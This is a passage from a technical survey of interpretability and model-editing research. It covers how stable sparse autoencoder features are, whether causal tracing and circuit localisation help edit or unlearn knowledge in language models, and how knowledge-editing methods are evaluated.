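Here $\lVert a \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute feature strengths. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest strengths for each token. BatchTopK applies the same limit on average across a batch, so some tokens can use more features than others.

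This objective rewards accurate, sparse reconstruction without reference to the concepts the model uses, and different dictionaries can be equally good at it. Suppose some activations are spread evenly around a circle. Three directions 120° apart can reproduce every point exactly, with at most two of them active at once. Rotating all three by 60° gives a new dictionary that is equally accurate and sparse. But each new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest old one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

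This is the same non-identifiability that can affect circuits. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls an autoencoder identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of the features. Identifiability is a minimum requirement for finding a model's "true" features, if it has any, because two substantially different dictionaries can't both be right.

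### How far training runs agree

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares autoencoders that differ only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one autoencoder with a unique counterpart in another, once by comparing encoder weights and once by comparing decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if both comparisons chose the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

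Two dictionaries of about 33,000 features, trained on Pythia-160M from different random seeds, shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even across nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35% of features appeared in only one dictionary. Many of the unshared features had clear descriptions that accurately predicted when they would be active, so a single run probably misses interpretable features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the training objective's many local optima, which let different starting weights lead to different solutions.

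The features that matter most to the model are more stable. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Around 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

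Gerasimov and colleagues then removed stable and unstable features from the reconstruction. Removing unstable features did much less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction than removing stable ones, even though the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely they are active. The unstable features also tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words.

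This is encouraging for edits to common concepts, but less so for rare ones. Rare concepts hardly affect a model's average performance, but someone may want to remove them for safety.

As a group, the unstable features occupied similar subspaces from run to run, much like the rotated directions on the circle, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane. The ordinary features reappeared almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared about 25% of the time. If real features behave this way, the subspace would be a more stable target than any single feature in it, but deleting the subspace would affect every concept that shares it. The researchers acknowledge that instability could have other causes.

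More training doesn't solve the problem completely. In the GPT-2 experiments, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. For one BatchTopK autoencoder on Google's Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction was almost as good with 25 million tokens as with 500 million. But the share of features that closely matched the 500-million-token version was only 2% with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million. A good reconstruction score is therefore poor evidence that someone else would find the same features.

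Looser matches can be misleading. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, automated descriptions mentioned medical words for one feature and mathematical expressions and code for the other.

*Position* (2025), which argues that the field should prioritise feature consistency, reports that careful choices of architecture and training can make consistency high. The GPT-2 results support this. An autoencoder with the older penalty on total strength had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for a TopK autoencoder with about as many active features. Gerasimov and colleagues avoided most of this loss by pooling features from several runs, keeping those most likely to reappear, and training the new dictionary briefly, though this method requires training several autoencoders to get one.

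### The same effect from different dictionaries

An edit can have a consistent effect even if the dictionary behind it changes. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used features to edit ResNet-18, a small image classifier fine-tuned on ten classes, including churches and golf balls. The autoencoder's input was the 512 numbers that feed the classifier's final layer. For each class, Flovik chose the feature with the largest average strength on that class's images, then shrank the final-layer weights according to how much the feature contributed to each input:

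$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij} \cdot \max(0,\ 1 - \alpha |c_j|)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ connects input $j$ to class $i$, $c_j$ is the feature's entry for that input, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. If $c_j$ is 0.5, an $\alpha$ of 1 halves the weight and an $\alpha$ of 2 removes it. Suppressing the church feature reduced accuracy on churches to nearly zero and had little effect on the other classes.

Flovik repeated the experiment with ten autoencoders trained from different starting weights and with the data in different orders. Their dictionaries differed, but the curves of church accuracy against $\alpha$ were nearly identical.

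The likely reason is that the method searches each dictionary for the feature that responds most to churches, instead of relying on a feature's number or label. All ten choices apparently lead to similar changes in the weights, so the effect can be stable even if "feature 12" means something different in every run. There would be no reason to expect the same result from editing feature 12 in every dictionary. Flovik doesn't report matching features between the dictionaries, so some of the difference between them could just be a change of order. The paper also cites Paulo and Belrose as evidence that features are stable, but they found nearly the opposite.

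*PhysSAE* (2026) reports a similar contrast in networks that solve physics equations. Features varied with the autoencoder's random seed, but a measure of where causal effects were concentrated was stable across networks trained with different seeds.

Flovik's test was fairly easy, with few classes and usually one dominant feature for each. On a dataset with 100 classes, features overlapped more between classes and strong edits did more damage elsewhere. The results also depended on the batch size used to fine-tune the classifier. With 8 to 16 images per batch, the edits could suppress every class, but with 64 to 128 they fully suppressed only some.

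Even with only ten classes, some features had effects beyond their obvious meaning. Suppressing a feature for towers reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, some of which are tall and narrow, but had little effect on churches. It also slightly raised accuracy on chain saws, which would be hard to predict from the feature's label. An edit that consistently suppresses its target class can therefore still affect other classes.

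### When the input changes

A feature also needs to respond consistently when someone rewords the input. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this as the share of the most active features that two inputs have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|I_k(a) \cap I_k(a')|}{k}$$

$I_k(a)$ is the set of the $k$ strongest features for an input. If each input has 100 such features and they share 70, the overlap is 70%. (The Jaccard overlap would be 70/130, or 54%.)

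Replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 66% to 73% across five combinations of model and autoencoder, but it never switched any of the individually selected features on or off. These were the strongest or weakest features for each input, so they were probably the hardest to switch. Deliberately chosen replacements could reduce the overlap to between 20% and 30% by changing a single token, and could switch off about 90% of the features selected for deactivation.

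The model's own activations changed much less. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to detect broad properties such as positive sentiment from the activations. After the deliberate changes, the share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This suggests that much of the fragility comes from the autoencoder, though a broad property can survive a change that alters finer details. Changing one word in a sentence of ten or twenty also changes its meaning slightly, so the ideal overlap is below 100%. The results give more reason to doubt that a list of active features summarizes what the model represents than to avoid editing one strong feature.

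Whether deleting a feature has the same effect on reworded inputs matters more for editing. Munigety tested this on the indirect object identification task, using a small autoencoder trained on GPT-2's activations at the final token. Each of the ten features tested responded strongly when a particular name, such as Mary, was the correct answer.

| Prompts | Average fall in logit difference after ablating the feature |
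|---|---|
| Original | 0.89 |
| New places and objects | 0.79 |
| New sentence frame | 0.42 |

The effect fell by more than half in the new frame, although the features' average strengths were only slightly lower (they ranged from 27 to 44, compared with 28 to 52 originally). The model's preference for the right name was also slightly weaker there, but this explains only a little of the drop, because the effect also fell as a share of that preference, from about 24% to 13%. The drop varied a lot by name. The feature for "Mary" kept most of its effect, which fell from 0.92 to 0.74, while the one for "Sid" lost nearly all of it, falling from 0.85 to 0.08.

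A feature can therefore be reliable for detection but unreliable as a target for editing. The size of the drop is uncertain because the average effect on original prompts was 0.67 in another test in the same paper. The study also covers only one small model and one task.

Even on the original prompts, the model still chose the right name 98% of the time when fifteen of the features were ablated at once. This is less surprising given that each feature concerns one name, so probably only one or two of the fifteen matter on any given prompt. The most selective features tended to have the smallest effects (a correlation of −0.56), but with only ten features this could easily be chance.

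Small changes to a model's weights can also mislead people who interpret features by looking at pictures. In *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) altered image classifiers to change their feature visualisations while reducing accuracy by less than 1%. A second method changed how whole visual circuits looked while largely preserving what they did.

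### Concepts split between features

Feature absorption occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a more general one on some inputs. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words that start with L, which may not activate on "lion" because "lion" has its own feature.

The sparsity penalty encourages an autoencoder to combine directions that occur together into one feature. Suppose the model represents "lion" as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with L" and one for the animal. An autoencoder with a separate feature for each direction needs both features active, with a total strength of 2. If it learns a single "lion" feature that points halfway between the two directions, it needs only that feature, at a strength of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, which lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

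Suppose someone deletes the "starts with L" feature to remove the model's knowledge of first letters. The deletion works on words without features of their own, but it doesn't affect "lion", because the "starts with L" feature was already inactive there. The "lion" feature still contains the information about the letter, and deleting it too would remove the information about the animal. A feature for a dangerous subject could have similar gaps, and a test that used only typical examples might miss them.

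Training on more data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh and colleagues found that autoencoders trained on less data often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million tokens. Absorption probably isn't the main reason that autoencoders trained with different seeds learn different features. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of absorption in their autoencoders for MLP layers, but they caution that the available test was designed mostly for the residual stream.

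### Comparisons with random networks and random features

A readable description is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these autoencoders scored about as well on reconstruction and automated descriptions as those for the trained models. The activations of a random network still depend on the words in the input, so an autoencoder can find patterns in them even though the network has learned nothing from text.

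*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. One baseline fixed the feature directions at random values. Another, called soft-frozen, let them move but required each to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The soft-frozen version nearly matched ordinary training. In Gemma-2-2B, its features scored 0.88 for the accuracy of their descriptions, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary version. It did at least as well on a test of editing facts, such as changing which country Paris is in without changing the language people speak there. This is weaker evidence against learned features than it first appears, because training can still move each soft-frozen direction a long way towards something useful. A cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves room for a learned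 component 0.6 times as long as the whole direction, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

Ordinary training had a clear advantage over the fully frozen baseline, which is a cleaner comparison. Frozen directions scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts, while trained ones scored 0.72 to 0.74. In another type of autoencoder, frozen directions explained 58% of the variance and trained ones explained 85%. But frozen directions could match trained ones at finding a single feature that predicts a given concept. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one will often fit by chance.

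Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders could recover known features, using synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, though they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common, which is another reason to doubt that a dictionary will contain a rare concept someone wants to remove. The researchers present their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on autoencoders themselves.

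Later work supports a more favourable view, at least of training. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026) reports that a trained dictionary scored 2.1 times as high as an untrained one on an evaluation based on ablating features, but only 1.19 times as high as a soft-frozen one, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on how much the baseline can learn. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) reports that trained autoencoders reconstructed activations better than ones with random directions in every setting, while using fewer active features.

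Checking whether features reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with a different seed distinguishes trained models from random ones better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although many features still had descriptions that scored well. The check requires training the autoencoder more than once.

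## Whether knowing where a behaviour is stored helps to edit it

Many editing methods are based on the assumption that the best place to change a behaviour is where the network stores or computes it. These "locate-then-edit" methods search for the components behind the behaviour and change only those. If the assumption is right, edits should work better at the located site than at other sites of the same size. Most tests of this assumption use facts, because it is easy to check whether a model still completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle".

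### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of denoising used to find where a model recalls a fact. The corrupted run uses the same prompt as the clean run but adds random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, then usually fails to give the correct answer, "Seattle". Restoring one internal value from the clean run makes "Seattle" more likely again, and that increase is the value's indirect effect.

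Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, knowing which layer holds a fact would be of little use for editing it.

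### Rewriting one entry in a key-value store

An MLP layer has two weight matrices. The first, followed by a nonlinear function, turns the residual stream into neuron activations, and the second, $W$, turns those activations into the layer's output. Meng and colleagues treat $W$ as a key-value store. The neuron activations at the last token of "Space Needle" are the key $k$, and the output $v = Wk$ is the value, which carries information about the subject, such as its location.

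Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), makes a chosen key $k_*$ produce a new value $v_*$ and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The key $k_*$ is the subject's neuron activations, averaged over 50 random openings placed before the subject. To get $v_*$, ROME uses gradient descent to find an output that makes the model predict the new answer, say "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The difference $v_* - Wk_*$ is the change required in the layer's output. $C$ is the covariance of keys (without subtracting their mean), estimated from Wikipedia text, and shows which directions in key space are common. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ shifts the edit towards whatever is unusual about $k_*$. The denominator scales the edit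 so that $k_*$ receives exactly the intended change.

Other keys receive part of the change too. For any key $k$, the output moves by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}$$

If $C$ is the identity matrix and all keys have length 1, the fraction is the dot product of the two keys. A landmark whose key has a dot product of 0.2 with the Space Needle's would receive 20% of the change. Later layers determine whether that is enough to alter the model's answer.

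The covariance can make this leak smaller or larger. Suppose the 0.2 comes entirely from one direction that both keys share. If $C$ is 4 along that direction and 1 elsewhere, the fraction that leaks is 0.05/0.85, or about 6%. If $C$ is 0.25 along it, the fraction is 0.8/1.6, or 50%. ROME's edits therefore leak less to keys that resemble the target in common ways than to keys that resemble it in rare ones.

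Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts. In GPT-2 XL, the edits made the false answer more likely than the true one in essentially every case, and for 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, the true answer was more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did worse on reworded prompts (87.9%) and much worse on similar subjects (40.4%).

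When ROME was tried at every combination of layer and token position, it worked best in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, which matches the causal tracing results. This match is better evidence that knowing where a fact is stored helps to edit it than success at a single site would be. But both results are averages over many facts, so they would also match if middle layers were easy to edit regardless of what they store.

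### Comparing location and edit success fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, looked at individual facts instead of averages. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured the tracing effect, which is the share of the lost probability that returned when they restored five adjacent MLP layers centred on that one. They then used ROME to replace the fact with a false one, with a separate edit at each of nine layers. The rewrite score is the increase in the false answer's probability $p$ as a share of the largest possible increase:

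$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

If the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.95, the score is 0.93/0.98 = 0.95.

Causal tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT usually make their edits. Edits still worked at almost every layer, with an average rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects had slightly lower scores (a correlation of −0.13), and in most layers there was no correlation. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

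The last comparison is weaker evidence against tracing than it seems. Edits rarely failed outside the last layer, so the difference between that layer and the others probably accounts for most of the variance and leaves little for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they measured success on rewordings and similar subjects. The conclusion also held for GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, and a different method of locating facts, which sets representations to zero.

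They then changed the editing problem to make it more like causal tracing.

| Problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | normal | make a false answer more likely |
| Tracing reversal | normal | make the answer from the corrupted run more likely |
| Fact erasure | normal | make the true answer less likely |
| Fact amplification | normal | make the true answer even more likely |
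| Fact forcing | noise added to the subject | make the true answer more likely |

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* tested each editing problem with ROME, MEMIT, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variance in edit success, which left plenty for the tracing effect to explain, but it never added more than 3.2%. The relationship was clearest for fact forcing with fine-tuning, where the tracing effect added a small but statistically reliable 3% or so. Fact forcing has the same noisy input and the same goal as causal tracing, and little practical use. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. The failure on fact erasure matters more for safety, since one would expect knowing where a fact is stored to help most when deleting it.

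Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers add to the residual stream. If so, causal tracing may correctly identify where the model carries a fact without showing where to edit it. They studied only short factual prompts in two models. They also compared whole layers, so a finer search might do better.

Some coarser findings from causal tracing do help with editing. ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject than at other tokens, and choosing one layer for all facts works better than choosing at random. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) tests layers chosen by causal mediation, the family of methods that includes causal tracing. In three models, these layers scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher overall, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the average of three random layers. Layers chosen by analysing gradients scored higher still.

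*HiEdit* (2026) reports that choosing layers separately for each fact also works better than choosing them at random, though edits at random layers still succeeded about 80% of the time. The method uses reinforcement learning to choose the layers, so its success doesn't show that those layers store the fact.

Researchers who still rely on causal tracing may also need to repeat it for each version of a model. In *Moir* (2026), the layer with the largest effect in Qwen3-8B moved from 8 to 14 after the model was trained to follow instructions.

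### Whether a successful edit shows where a behaviour is

When changing a component changes a behaviour as expected, researchers often conclude that the behaviour is located in that component. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this reasoning in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads.

Wang and Veitch first repeated an earlier study that used linear probes to find the 16 attention heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. The edit takes the average difference between a head's activations on true and false answers and adds a multiple of it to that head's output. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, this made the model more truthful while keeping its answers informative. Wang and Veitch then made the same edit to random sets of 16 heads. This worked significantly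 worse, and often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the usual standard, this is good evidence that the located heads have a special role in truthfulness.

However, both the choice of heads and the vectors came from the same activations. If a head's activations barely distinguish true from false answers, the vector for that head will be mostly noise. The random heads may therefore have failed because they received poor edits. To check, Wang and Veitch trained an edit for each set of heads to make true answers more likely relative to false ones:

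$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + \langle a, o \rangle \sum_{h \in S} W_h b_h$$

Here $r$ is the residual stream after the layer, $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, $W_h$ is the output matrix of head $h$, and $S$ is the chosen set. Training adjusts $a$, which sets the strength of the edit for each input, and $b_h$, which sets its direction.

With trained edits, the 16 located heads did about as well as training every layer's attention output weights, but the random heads that had failed before were often just as effective. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 random heads one at a time, and 5 of them matched the full training, though none of the 5 had high probe accuracy. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the behaviour is stored at the edited site, unless equally well-optimised edits fail elsewhere.

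The single-head result is a little less striking because the edit acts through one head, but its strength $\langle a, o \rangle$ depends on all 32 heads in the layer, so it can use information from the others. The located heads also kept a small advantage when the test compared the probabilities of fixed answers instead of judging what the model wrote. These results cover one broad behaviour in one model, and editing a narrower behaviour might succeed at fewer sites.

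Edits work at many sites, which is good news for someone who only wants more truthful answers. It is less reassuring for someone trying to remove a behaviour, because an optimised edit may add a new influence on the output and leave the original mechanism in place.

### Erasing the old answer

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that the location of an edit can matter. It divides factual recall into two stages. In the lookup stage, MLP layers add information about the subject, such as an athlete's sport, to the residual stream. In the extraction stage, later components turn that information into an answer. Editing the extraction stage may change the answer to one kind of question but leave the information available for answering other kinds.

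Guo and colleagues located the lookup stage for athletes by training probes to read the sport from each layer's activations and choosing the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probing, so they patched paths between components to find MLPs that act through the extraction stage. They then fine-tuned only the lookup layers to give new answers for 16 or 64 facts, adding terms to the training objective to preserve other facts and ordinary text prediction.

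The baselines included components chosen by causal tracing, random components, random MLPs, all MLPs and the whole model. The lookup, traced and random selections all had the same number of trainable parameters, so the comparison is fairly strong. Guo and colleagues report results averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The training prompts had the form "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of". On multiple-choice tests, only the edits to the lookup layers carried over to a meaningful extent for individual athletes, and their accuracy on the new answers was more than 40% higher than after edits elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten information after edits to the lookup layers, but as much as 63% after edits guided by causal tracing.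 A likely reason is that probes could still read the original sport almost perfectly from the early layers after the traced edits.

The advantage did not hold for every kind of edit. When the edit assigned golf to every athlete in one sport, most locations did about equally well. The relearning test could distinguish between locations only for edits to individual athletes, because the models relearned whole sports too easily and CounterFact facts hardly at all, wherever the edit was made.

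These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Edits to many different layers can make a model give a new answer to a familiar kind of prompt, but only some of those edits can also stop the old answer from surfacing in other ways. Guo and colleagues also found causal tracing a poor guide to where to edit, since edits based on it were often no better than updating the whole model.

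Other work on unlearning, which means removing specific knowledge from a trained model, has mixed results. *SoK* (2025), a survey, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly selected regions worked as well as changing regions identified as storing the knowledge. *CLUE* (2025) reports that methods that first locate the relevant weights preserve other abilities better than fine-tuning without locating them. But that comparison can't show whether the advantage comes from changing the right weights or from changing fewer of them.

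Methods for locating a fact in an ordinary model also can't be checked independently, because nobody knows where the model stores it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) got around this by planting information at known locations. They trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and driver's licences. They divided the people into six groups, three whose details were to be forgotten and three whose details were to be kept. Each group's data could update only its own random 5% of the eligible weights.

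Current unlearning methods usually stopped the models from giving the details, but they targeted the planted weights imprecisely, and attacks could recover them. When Boglioni and colleagues supplied the data's true location in the weights, even a simple gradient-based method erased it well and resisted these attacks. Accurate localisation can therefore help, at least when the data to be forgotten has its own weights.

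Ordinary training does not create this separation. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and unlearning methods fixed and varied only the model. More disentangled models had a better trade-off between forgetting and retaining with all three methods tested. Where unwanted and useful knowledge share weights, knowing exactly where the unwanted knowledge is stored might therefore help much less than it did in LACUNA.

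### Removing an unwanted cue from a classifier

Features found by sparse autoencoders can also guide an edit. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, every professor was male and every nurse female, so the classifier could get every example right by relying on gender. On a balanced set, it identified the profession only 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time.

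Marks and colleagues found a circuit of 67 features behind the classifier's decisions. They looked at the text that activated each feature, judged 55 to be irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. Their method, SHIFT, needs no examples of male nurses or female professors, but people have to recognise the unwanted features.

| Method | Profession accuracy | Match with gender | Accuracy on worst group |
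|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier limited to named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Ablate 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Ablate 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrain on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Train on balanced data from the start | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

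If the classifier's answers match gender 50% of the time, they give no information about gender. SHIFT came close to 50%, and with retraining it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. It also did much better than ablating the same number of neurons, even though those neurons were chosen using data that SHIFT didn't have.

None of these baselines ablated 55 random features. Choosing them from the whole dictionary would make a weak control, because most would have little to do with gender. Choosing 55 at random from the 67 in the circuit would make a stronger one. On average, this would remove about 45 of the 55 irrelevant features and 10 of the 12 relevant ones, so the comparison would show how much the human judgements added.

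Other researchers got similar results with different tools. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) used another circuit discovery method on three language models and did about as well as SHIFT. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) replaced the human judgements with automatic selection and still greatly reduced the reliance on gender, but that selection used balanced data. The effect looks fairly reliable for this task, where the unwanted cue is a familiar concept and the classifier has only two possible answers.

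### Circuits as guides for editing

An edited fact is of limited use if the model can't reason with it. If someone edits a football coach's nationality, for example, the model should also change its answer when asked for the head of state of the coach's country. Models edited with ROME often fail to do this. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 Large edited with ROME correctly answered 53.0% of direct questions about edited facts but only 15.0% of questions that required several steps.

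The MCircKE paper found that multi-step questions engage components in the middle and late layers that direct questions don't. Its method uses EAP-IG to find a circuit for a multi-step question, then trains small additions to the weight matrices in that circuit and freezes the rest. On multi-step questions in GPT-2 Large, MCircKE scored 50.4%, compared with 24.1% for the same kind of training applied to the whole model. The best earlier method, CaKE, which trains on generated multi-step examples, scored 35.0%. In the larger GPT-J, MCircKE's lead over CaKE was only about 3 percentage points.

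These scores compare MCircKE with other editing methods, but not with training the same number of randomly chosen weight matrices, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the choice of circuit. MCircKE also uses the multi-step chain to find its circuit, while ROME uses only the single fact, so some of MCircKE's lead may come from having information about the kind of question in the test.

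In *SCAN*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) edit features instead of weight matrices. They use transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. For each fact, they trace a circuit of transcoder features, keep those active at the last token of the subject, and adjust what these features add to the model. After 1,000 successive edits on CounterFact, three models gave the new answer every time on the original prompts and 87% to 98% of the time on rewordings. Their answers to unrelated prompts stayed correct 92% to 95% of the time.

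SCAN was compared with other editing methods, but not with edits to an equal number of random features. It also stores its edits separately and applies one only if the new prompt activates enough of the same features. Much of its success may therefore come from applying edits only when they are relevant. Location does help to identify when an edit is relevant. In Qwen3-8B, features at the last token of the subject had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.59 between a prompt and its rewording, and 0.16 between prompts about different subjects. With all the features in the circuit, the averages were 0.26 and 0.30, so the overlap couldn't distinguish rewordings from prompts about different subjects.

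Circuits may also help predict what will be hard to remove. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, scored training examples by how closely their circuits resembled those of examples that were easy or hard to unlearn. Compared with the standard set, examples predicted to be hard lowered unlearning success by an average of 14.1 points, and those predicted to be easy raised it by 3.3. The hard examples tended to use longer paths through later layers. The score could warn an editor that a deletion is likely to be incomplete, though it doesn't identify which weights to change.

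### Which kinds of localisation have helped

The strongest evidence that localisation helps editing comes from factual recall, when the goal is more than changing one answer. Targeting the lookup stage made edits harder to bypass, and targeting a reasoning circuit helped models use edited facts. Editing the lookup layers also worked better than editing random selections with the same number of trainable parameters, whereas edits to reasoning circuits were compared with other editing methods. Choosing features by their meaning has worked well for removing a gender cue, but this was not tested against an equally strict control.

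Knowing which layer carries a particular fact has been much less useful for replacing that fact. Choosing attention heads with probes also had no clear advantage for improving truthfulness once the edits were optimised. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) sensibly treats evidence about where a behaviour is stored as only one input when choosing which weights to update.

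## What else changes when weights are edited

A weight edit changes a matrix that the model uses on every input, so it can affect much more than the targeted fact. Researchers check for this with a few standard tests, but edited models can pass them all and still be badly damaged. The tests are narrow, and the damage often appears only after many edits.

### The standard tests on one fact

*Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) lists three criteria. Reliability, or edit success, means that the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation means that it also gives the new answer when that prompt is reworded. The third is locality, which the paper measures on unrelated questions.

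Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, built a set of 19,249 edits, each with a question for every criterion. One edit teaches a model that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola. The success test uses the same question as the edit, "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the paraphrase test rewords it as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" The locality test uses a question about when the clock tower in London was built.

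A model could pass all three tests and still fail to name Coppola's wife. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced the MEMIT method, notes that "Tim Cook is CEO of Apple" and "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook" need separate edits. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that edits often fail to carry through to related facts, so the model might also give the wrong birthplace for Stern's husband. A two-word answer doesn't show whether the model would name the right husband throughout a long biography of Stern. The clock tower has so little to do with Stern that the question about it could easily miss harm to similar facts or to other abilities, such as arithmetic.

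CounterFact's locality test is stricter because it uses similar subjects, but its success score only requires the new answer to be more likely than the old one, even if both are very unlikely. A model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50%.

### Letting the model write its own answer

Many evaluations use teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct answer so far and predicts only the next token. Suppose the correct answer is "Horacio Coppola", each name is one token, and an edited model would answer "Man Ray". The test marks the first token wrong, then supplies "Horacio", after which the model may well produce "Coppola". If it does, it scores 50%, even though both tokens of its own answer would have been wrong. The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so it doesn't measure anything the model would have added.

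Yang and colleagues removed these aids one at a time. The table gives the success of single ROME edits on Llama-3-8B for a sample of 3,000 questions.

| How they scored the answer | Question alone | Question with task instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of tokens correct | 98.5% | 93.0% |
| Model writes the answer, cut to the correct length | 96.7% | 85.1% |
| Same, but another language model judges it | 95.4% | 78.3% |
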